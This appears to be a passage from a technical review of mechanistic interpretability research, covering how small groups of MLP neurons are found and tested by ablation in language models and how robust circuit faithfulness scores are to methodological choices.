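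Scoring only the last token also misses any steps of a computation that happen at earlier tokens. In "2+5=", neurons at earlier positions may process the two numbers before neurons at the equals sign add them, and the search can find only the second group.

The next step connects neurons that appear together unusually often. Raw counts would favour neurons that appear on many prompts, so Shilov and colleagues used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. They connected two neurons if their z-score was at least 8 and they shared at least five prompts. For example, if one neuron appears on 100,000 of the ten million prompts and another on 10,000, they would share about 100 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 180 shared prompts would give a z-score of 8. Two neurons that appear on the same 20,000 prompts and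 nowhere else would have a z-score of about 3,000.

A community-detection algorithm then divides this graph into groups that are densely connected inside. The search uses the constant Potts model, which looks for the division with the highest value of

Σ [w − γ · n(n − 1)/2], summed over all groups

where w is the sum of the z-scores on a group's connections, n is its number of neurons and γ is the resolution. Six neurons form 15 pairs, so at γ = 256 grouping them beats leaving them all separate only if their z-scores average more than 256 per pair. A higher γ therefore produces smaller groups. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed this measure because the usual alternative, modularity, can miss small groups in a large network. The algorithm that searches for the best division comes from Traag, Waltman and van Eck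 (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*. It guarantees that every group is connected, whereas its predecessor could return a group in separate pieces.

The algorithm assigns each neuron to a single group at any one resolution, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by running the algorithm at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pooling the results. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and removed 17 "always-on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

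### The three tests

Neurons that appear together need not do anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups by zero ablation on ten million new prompts. Each test covers a set of layers S, which can be any combination of the layers in which the group has neurons. Write p for the intact model's next-token probabilities:

community necessity = KL(p ‖ p with the group's neurons in S zeroed)

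sufficiency = KL(p ‖ p with all other MLP neurons in S zeroed)

layer necessity = KL(p ‖ p with all MLP neurons in S zeroed)

All three leave the always-on neurons in place. A group passes on a prompt if both necessity values are at least 0.7 and the sufficiency value is at most 0.2. If the model originally gave the next token a probability of 100%, a KL divergence of 0.7 would mean the probability had fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean it had fallen to about 82%.

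Layer necessity makes the sufficiency test informative. If the MLP neurons in S did not affect a prediction, any group of neurons would count as sufficient for it.

Even a group that passes is only part of an explanation, because all the attention heads and the MLP blocks outside S still work normally and may do most of the computation. Zero ablation can also remove a constant signal that later layers rely on, as Yavuz found with questions about capital cities. Keeping the always-on neurons in place reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

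### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To see whether the group also works on "an" prompts in general, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 such prompts at random, whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. They tested six of the group's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The intact model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57.

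| MLP neurons zeroed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers were enough to stand in for the rest on most of these prompts. Zeroing the six neurons changed the model's top word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". It had little effect on some stock phrases, such as "to give you an", where the model presumably predicts "example" for other reasons. Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing.

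Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers. The indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small showed the same pattern, and the explanation may be similar. Without those six neurons, the other neurons in these layers may push the model towards words that do not fit "an".

### All 64 subsets

Shilov and colleagues then tested what the six neurons contribute individually and in combination. They took 100 prompts on which the group passes, zeroed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 subsets of the six (a group of 12 would have 4,096). In the table, L14 means the group's neuron in layer 14.

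| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| L5 and L14 | 0.07 |
| L5 and L12 | About 0.2 |
| All except L5 and L14 | 0.65 |
| L14 only | 0.68 |
| All except L5, L12 and L14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron L14 contributes the most individually, but removing it or any other single neuron changes almost nothing. However, removing L5, L12 and L14 together does serious damage. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

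Such a pattern can arise without any interaction between the neurons. Suppose that a consonant word's logit is 4 higher than a vowel word's when all six neurons are removed, and that each neuron independently shifts the difference by 2 towards the vowel word. With all six, the vowel word leads by 8 and has a probability of 99.97%. Removing one neuron lowers this only to 99.8%, removing three lowers it to 88%, and removing all six lowers it to 2%. The neurons' contributions add up to more than is needed to favour the vowel word. KL divergence stays small when the probabilities barely change, even if the logits shift, so measuring logits would better show whether the neurons also compensate for one another.

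The same test on three other groups showed that redundancy varies. One group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, has seven neurons in four layers between 23 and 27. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A group can therefore pass the same three tests whether it tolerates the loss of any member or depends on a single neuron.

### What the groups do

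The search found thousands of groups, many with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. The table shows how ablating some of them changed the model's top prediction.

| Function | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Detect a plural "-s" | 9 | 7 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are | leaders |
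| Copy a name | 7 | 4 | "malware camouflages as Delta.exe should check the" | Delta | location |
| Multiply | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Add | 8 | 2 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |

The multiplication group also passes the test on simple arithmetic such as "2*8=" and on conversions from kilometres to miles. The addition group has eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19, so it can include at most eight of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues found. It may be the central part of that larger set and work on many kinds of text, or the search may have split up the set.

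To measure the mix of behaviours, Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the 5,281 groups found at γ = 256 that passed on at least ten new prompts. For each group, they gave the language model up to 100 of those prompts, with the predictions before and after ablation.

| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of the prompts they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
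| Suppressing a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Completing split words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Copying, recall and arithmetic | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Anything else | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Still, the differences between the columns are large. The few grammar groups each apply to many prompts, while most phrase groups apply only to their own phrase. Word suppression is concentrated in the last layers. Copying, recall and arithmetic peak in layers 17 to 22, which contain the addition neurons.

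### How much of the model's behaviour they cover

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. This share fell to 8.7% when the same group had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least 12. Small groups account for much of the one-layer share, which was still 6.7% when groups were limited to 16 neurons instead of 128. Combining resolutions helped, since the best single one reached only 5.7%, but increasing their number to 14 raised the share only to 10.37%.

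The method has many chances to succeed on each prompt, because any of thousands of groups can pass, in any combination of its layers. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared the real groups with shuffled ones, which they made by swapping neurons between groups within each layer. Every group kept its size and layers, and every neuron stayed in the same number of groups. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts.

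The 3% baseline for shuffled groups comes from a separate, smaller experiment, which built its groups from one million prompts. In that experiment the real groups covered 9.94% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%, a fairer comparison than 10.3% against 3%. The baseline is also strict, because it reuses neurons from groups that had already passed on at least one prompt. A shuffled group may pass because one influential neuron accounts for most of the effect in a layer. The real groups still covered over three times as many prompts, so the grouping itself matters. But the 3% applies only to the one-layer test, and the gap between real and shuffled groups might be much larger or smaller across 12 layers.

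The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons. Groups built from activations alone covered 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Groups built from gradients alone covered 6.31%. The scores therefore need to reflect how strongly the prediction depends on a neuron, not just how active the neuron is.

On nearly 90% of prompts, the search found no group that passed. Some of those predictions may depend on too many neurons for any small group to account for a layer. inneratom-ai's count of tens of thousands of neurons per token suggests this, although that test covered all the layers at once. Other groups may appear too rarely in the data, or lie outside the top five in their layers. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training produces dedicated neurons for computations that are frequent and need exact answers, such as closing a bracket. They did not test this,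 and frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find.

The search is particularly likely to miss factual recall. Shone and Dunlap found that recall usually depends on many neurons, which makes a small necessary group less likely. Shilov and colleagues also scored and ablated neurons at the end of the prompt, whereas Meng and colleagues located recall at the last token of the subject's name, which tends to come much earlier.

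## Testing every subset of a neuron group

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the lion who kills the hero's father. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons that an attribution graph had linked to the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero's name. Yavuz reports that the probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

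This is good evidence that the 18 neurons jointly influence the answer. The comparison with random neurons makes it unlikely that removing any 18 neurons would have had the same effect. But the experiment does not show how many of the 18 are necessary, whether other neurons could produce the same change, or whether the group matters when the riddle is worded differently. Yavuz notes that Goodfire had not published how it chose the group's size or which values it substituted to remove the neurons. Goodfire's broader case for neurons does not depend on this example, since Tigges and colleagues tested it in other ways.

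Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 MLP neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, which is few enough to test them all. Shilov and colleagues also tested every subset, for groups of six to nine neurons, but they kept each subset and zeroed the other MLP neurons in the same layers, whereas Yavuz overwrote each subset and left the rest of the model intact.

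### How the subset test works

The score is the logit difference, which Yavuz calls the margin. For each question, the test has four steps:

1. Use attribution to estimate each neuron's effect.
2. Overwrite the most promising neurons one at a time and measure their actual effects.
3. Form a group from the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
4. Overwrite every subset of the 12 at the last token of the prompt, and record how far the margin falls.

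Yavuz reports each effect as a share of the original margin. A value of 0.27 means the margin fell by 27%, and a value above 1 means the model now scores the wrong answer above the correct one, which Yavuz calls a flip.

A subset is minimal if it has the required effect and none of its smaller subsets does. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy circuit to show that removing one neuron at a time is not always enough to check this. Three components carry the values x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output always equals x₂. Removing any single component breaks this, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output correct. Yavuz's original check had this weakness, and the corrected version tests every smaller subset. The two checks can give different results only if the components interact.

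### A group that passed the usual checks

This report earlier used the capital-city experiment with Qwen3-0.6B to warn about zero ablation. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions barely changed it. Without that second result, the subset test makes the group look convincing.

Each subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), and no pair of neurons had a measurable interaction. The subsets also ranked in nearly the same order when Yavuz reworded a question, with correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%, while zeroing random neurons again had almost no effect. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even when the two answer options swapped places.

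These results are consistent with neurons that supply the same signal on every question. Suppose a selected neuron's activation is 2.5 on one question and 2.4 on another, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the margin. Zeroing the neuron on the first question lowers the margin by 1.0, but replacing its activation with the value from the other question lowers the margin by only 0.04. Zeroing a random neuron that has an activation of 0.1 and adds 0.01 per unit lowers the margin by 0.001. Zeroing therefore makes the selected neuron look a thousand times as important as the random one, although its activation hardly differs between the two questions.

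A random-neuron control overwrites randomly chosen neurons with the same replacement value, here 0, and can show that the selected neurons have unusual influence. A content-matched control overwrites the selected neurons with their values from a comparable question, which tests whether their influence depends on what the question is about. Yavuz tried values from questions with the same correct letter, values from questions with the other correct letter, and an average. None of them changed the margin by more than about 1%. This is roughly what we would expect if the neurons' effects were nearly additive, because their activations typically varied by only about 5% of their size.

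The control can detect only information that differs between the questions it compares. If the 12 neurons represented the general idea of a capital city, their activations would be just as steady, and the control would not detect it. The neurons might also support the two-option format, which every prompt shared. Testing these possibilities would require activations from questions on other subjects and in other formats.

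*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about interpretability in general. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that researchers should test a finding against explicit alternative explanations and quantify the uncertainty. Here, using random neurons tests whether any 12 neurons would do, and using values from other questions tests whether the neurons supply something every question needs.

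Another possible explanation is that the intervention pushes the selected neurons further from their normal range than the random ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this. It sets neurons linked to one language to their average values on other languages, then moves random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the random neurons had about 1% of the effect and harmed the target language and other languages equally. This control would have been useful in the capital-city experiment, where zeroing moved the neurons by about 20 times their typical variation, but it would not have shown whether the neurons carried anything specific to a question.

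### Changing "Scar" to "Simba"

Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer, to match the Goodfire example more closely. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires identifying Simba and then Scar. Arora and colleagues had already steered small groups of neurons on such questions, and Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

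The three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, answered nearly all the single steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer. For each model, Yavuz kept the questions it answered correctly with a margin of at least 1, which left 10 or 11.

The experiment then copied the 12 neurons' activations from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the combined question. These are some of the answers from Qwen3-1.7B:

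| Question | Intact model | 12 neurons patched |
|---|---|---|
| Killer of the Lion King hero's father | Scar | Simba |
| Capital of the Eiffel Tower's country | Paris | France |
| Continent of the country whose capital is Nairobi | Africa | Kenya |
| Country of the Beatles' home city | England | Liverpool, England |
| First name of Steve Wozniak's co-founder at Apple | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |

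The margin flipped on 28 of the 32 model–question pairs, and on 26 of them the written answer began with the intermediate answer. The 26 include "Liverpool, England", which still contains the right country. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, but Yavuz drew only one random group per question.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
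| Answers flipped by the full group | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answers beginning with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Median effect of the full group, as a share of the margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Same neurons, with values from an unrelated two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The last row, the content-matched control, gives a mixed result. Values from an unrelated question reproduced roughly half the effect, so much of the change comes from disrupting the right answer and does not require "Simba". The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 1.40 for Qwen. Still, the unrelated values typically left the right answer slightly ahead, while the matching values put the intermediate answer clearly ahead.

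Changes in the two answers' logits also suggest that patching transfers some content. The median patch raised the intermediate answer's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. When Yavuz instead chose 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation and zeroed them, the right answer's logit fell more (by 5.4) and the intermediate answer's rose less (by 2.7). In Qwen3-1.7B, patching produced the intermediate answer on nine of the 11 questions, while zeroing did so on six, including the Lion King one. On a question about the birthplace of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter, zeroing produced "France", which is neither the right answer nor the intermediate one.

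### The smallest subsets that are enough

Few of the flips needed all 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect grew gradually as the subsets got larger. The table shows how many questions flipped at each minimum subset size.

| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Questions, Qwen3-1.7B | Questions, Llama-3.2-1B | Questions, Gemma-3-1B |
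|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons are "enough" here if overwriting them changes the answer. Shilov and colleagues instead tested whether neurons could produce the right answer with the other MLP neurons zeroed. The numbers here are small compared with the many neurons that Shone and Dunlap usually had to change before a model got a fact wrong, possibly because Yavuz's patches push the models towards a mistake they often make anyway.

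Two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer for 3 of the 10 flipped questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Circuits made of edges can also have alternatives with little overlap. But Yavuz identified the disjoint neuron subsets from the margin, without checking what the model wrote. Yavuz checked the written answer for only four small subsets, all for the Lion King question in Qwen. Each produced "Simba", and all four shared the same two neurons.

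Overwriting either of these disjoint subsets changes the answer even though the other remains intact. The subsets are therefore not backups for each other, because a subset that could fully replace the other would have kept the answer unchanged.

### Why confidence matters

Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model's original margin was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. At a margin of 4, the right answer is about 55 times as probable as the intermediate one.

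This pattern would arise if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose that patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If the margin is 2, patching any four neurons flips the answer, and the group contains three non-overlapping sets of four. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. The group therefore looks replaceable in the first case and indispensable in the second, even though each neuron has the same effect in both.

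Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results. The questions also differ in more than their margins. On the seven questions that all three models answered correctly, disjoint subsets existed for one question in Qwen, four in Llama and five in Gemma. Different questions therefore don't fully explain the difference between models, but Qwen also had the largest margins on these seven.

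### Do the effects add up and transfer?

The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted each subset's effect fairly well, with R² between 0.84 and 0.90. The joint effects were somewhat smaller than the sums, with slopes of about 0.8. For example, if the single-neuron effects in a subset add up to 2.0, patching the whole subset lowers the margin by about 1.6.

Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction large enough to count. The models ran at low numerical precision, which weakens this evidence against interactions. Yavuz measured maximum discrepancies of 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model, and counted an interaction only if it was at least three times as large. In the noisiest model, an interaction below 1.5 logits would not have counted. Each group has 66 pairs, so many smaller interactions could together account for the slope.

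Yavuz's choice of candidates also favours an additive result, because all 12 neurons came from rankings of individual effects, measured or estimated. A neuron that matters only when others are missing, like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, could score near zero on both rankings and be left out of the group.

The order of the subsets hardly changed when Yavuz reworded a question, with typical rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, though the sizes of the effects could still have differed. To test whether a group also worked on other questions, Yavuz patched the same 12 neurons in a different two-step question, using values from that question's own first step. The median effect fell to between 0.09 and 0.18 of the margin, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin on the original question.

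In the capital-city experiment, by contrast, the group worked almost as well on new questions. Together with the content-matched control, this suggests that the group had little to do with any particular city. Whether transfer supports an interpretation therefore depends on what the neurons are supposed to represent. For example, a "Lion King" group should work on other questions about the film but have little effect on questions about the Eiffel Tower.

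### From 1.7 billion parameters to 32 billion

Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons or Qwen3-32B, which was too large for the available hardware. Yavuz does not claim to refute the demonstration. The largest model in the subset tests has 1.7 billion parameters, and no model had more than 11 two-step questions. Larger models may need larger subsets. inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rises with model size, but it measured prediction error on ordinary text instead of changes in a particular answer.

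The smallest subsets are also only the smallest that can be formed from the 12 candidates. Another group might contain a smaller subset, or one that works without any of the 12. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token, so the test could not detect computation at earlier tokens, such as those in the film's title.

### What to report, and what it costs

Yavuz proposes that anyone who demonstrates the effect of a neuron group should report a content-matched control as well as random neurons, the sizes of the subsets that are enough to produce the effect, and the model's original margin. The original margin is easy to report because the researcher has to measure it anyway. A content-matched control takes only a few more runs, but it requires suitable comparison questions.

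Ablating groups of different sizes can show how widely an effect is spread, even without testing every subset. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* tests SAE features selected for their role in copying earlier text. Ablating the top 50 lowered copying accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for 50 random features. The top five accounted for only 2.6 points, so many features contributed to the effect.

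Testing every subset soon becomes impractical as groups grow. Greedy search needs fewer tests. It starts with the full group and drops a neuron whenever the remaining ones still flip the answer. Hadad and colleagues show that one pass takes a number of tests proportional to the group's size, n. Repeating the passes until removing any single neuron would stop the rest from flipping the answer takes at most on the order of n² tests.

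| Group | Neurons | All subsets | n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz's groups | 12 | 4,096 | 144 |
| Goodfire's Lion King group | 18 | 262,144 | 324 |
| The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 268 million | 784 |
| Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit | About 200 | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 40,000 |

Greedy search returns a single subset, which may not be the smallest and can depend on the order in which the search tries the neurons. In one more run, the researcher can overwrite only the neurons that the search dropped. If the answer still flips, the group contains two non-overlapping subsets that are each enough to flip it. If it does not, the group might still contain a different pair of such subsets.

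For a group as large as Goodfire's 18 neurons, a researcher could also test only the small subsets. Testing every subset of up to four neurons takes 4,047 runs, slightly fewer than testing every subset of a 12-neuron group.

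## How faithful the circuit descriptions are

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour with the rest of the model ablated in a particular way. The intact model may produce the behaviour differently. Yavuz's disjoint neuron subsets were one sign of this problem, because either subset could change the answer by itself. Studies of larger circuits, most of them made of heads, blocks and edges, give a better idea of how common the problem is.

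### The choices behind a score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that go into a circuit's faithfulness score: the size of the units; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. Among seven published studies, no two made the same six choices.

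Miller and colleagues then rescored Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. The original score of 87% came from ablating whole heads with averages and treating each token position separately. Ablating edges instead raised the median score to well over 100%, even though edge ablation best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Using values from single sentences instead of averages tended to lower the score, and so did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one.

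A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. The first method gives the circuit a perfect score even though it doesn't match the model on either sentence. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the Wang circuit's scores on individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

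The choice of ablation also affects tests on models with a known circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly on two programs compiled with Tracr unless it ablated with zeros. One of the programs calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". The only useful information carried by one of its edges is the tokens' positions, which are the same on every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input does no harm, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the edges that matter under resampling, and ACDC then recovered it perfectly, as did two other methods that they had adapted to edges.

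The choice of ablation thus partly defines the task. If everything outside an indirect-object circuit is set to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model expect a name. Using averages from similar sentences instead preserves that information, so the circuit needs only the components that select between the names.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual expectations of a circuit into statistical tests of how well it preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, built into a model by hand, met these expectations, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

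### Selected edges or all outgoing edges

When a search selects edges, researchers can score the resulting circuit in two ways. Suppose a circuit contains one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. Edge-level scoring keeps that edge and corrupts the other 49. Source-level scoring keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies score at the source level.

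They measured the difference on Pythia, a family of open models, using a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. In the largest model they tested, with 1.4 billion parameters, the edges that ACDC selected under all five test conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the gap was 22 points.

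The 85-point difference is close to a worst case, because the shared core is an incomplete circuit and source-level scoring restores many of the missing edges. ACDC's full circuits for the same model averaged 88% at the edge level, so source-level scoring could have added at most 12 points. Restoring edges can also lower a score if those edges carry signals against the right answer. That may be why Miller and colleagues found higher scores for edges than for whole heads in the indirect-object circuit.

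Some circuits are only lists of components, such as Haider and colleagues' node circuits or the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Source-level scoring is the right test of such a list, but it gives no evidence about how the components are connected.

### Circuits that look different but work alike

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. Their prompts have the form "A B C D ... A B C", where the right continuation is D. They drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture that reflected normal word frequency. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

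The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare words were larger.

To test this apparent specialisation, Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one band to the shared core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuits.

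The search itself accounts for much of the variation. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same band, yet each circuit worked almost as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the edges' own band, which they attribute to the type of ablation because it disappeared when they ablated with zeros. But zero ablation brought accuracy close to zero in the three largest models, leaving little to compare. A test that does not use the circuits is more convincing. They replaced the model's internal state at the last token with its state on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether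 the two prompts came from the same band.

Finding no specialisation is informative only if these methods can detect it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. ACDC's circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

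This control shows that the methods can detect separate mechanisms, but it is an easy case because one rule depends mainly on heads and the other on MLPs. If rare and common words used different neurons in the same MLP block, the main experiment could miss the difference, because ACDC treats the block as one unit. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once. Makou and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, circuits again worked well across bands, but those for rare words were not consistently larger.

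### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on Boolean functions, such as returning 1 only if both inputs are 1. The networks were small enough that every possible explanation could be listed. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Circuits are therefore not guaranteed to be unique in general, but trained language models might have less ambiguity in practice.

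*All Circuits Lead to Rome* provides evidence from GPT-2 small, including the two indirect-object circuits mentioned earlier, which shared only 96 edges. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. The real ones shared about twice as many even though the second search penalised overlap, so some edges may be hard to replace. Chen and colleagues, however, describe the overlap as close to chance.

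Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are already active in the intact model, unlike backups that take over after damage. Another of their results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

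They also ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty. The circuits had about 930 edges each and an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. The circuits may overlap more than this suggests, since an edge with an 85% chance of appearing in each run would have only a 4% chance of appearing in all 20. The 11 edges were also over 90% accurate by themselves, which suggests that the circuits have something in common.

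From these 11, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The chain may work by a shortcut. The head's query and key inputs are switched off, so it must attend to all tokens equally. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, the repeated name's score falls twice as much, leaving the correct name with the higher score. The chain would then produce the right answer without the S-inhibition heads or the name movers, which are mainly responsible for the answer in the intact model.

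The definition of success affects how many circuits qualify. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to match the full model's whole output distribution, any two circuits for the indirect-object task shared at least 34% of their edges. When they rewarded only the right answer, the minimum overlap fell to 6.4%. Haider and colleagues also searched for circuits that match the whole distribution, which may help explain why their results were consistent.

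According to Chen and colleagues' theory, a loose criterion allows many solutions when edges make roughly additive contributions to the answer, because many different subsets can have almost the same total. Suppose 20 edges each add 1 to the logit difference and the circuit needs a total of 10. Any 10 edges are enough, so there are 184,756 equally good circuits. A strict test of the logit difference would show that each circuit reaches only half of the full model's value, but a test of accuracy would not.

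The choice of sentences also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges of the short chain, the search no longer found good circuits for the whole task, but it did once they separated sentences that begin "Mary and John" from those that begin "John and Mary", with John as the repeated name in both. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But within each group the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed without detecting the repetition.

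### Several mechanisms in one task

Averaging over a dataset can also merge different mechanisms into a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to build circuits from the top 5% of edges in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

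| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as the separate ones, and its combination of two mechanisms is visible in its edges but not in its scores. Of its edges, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both, while 2% are in neither.

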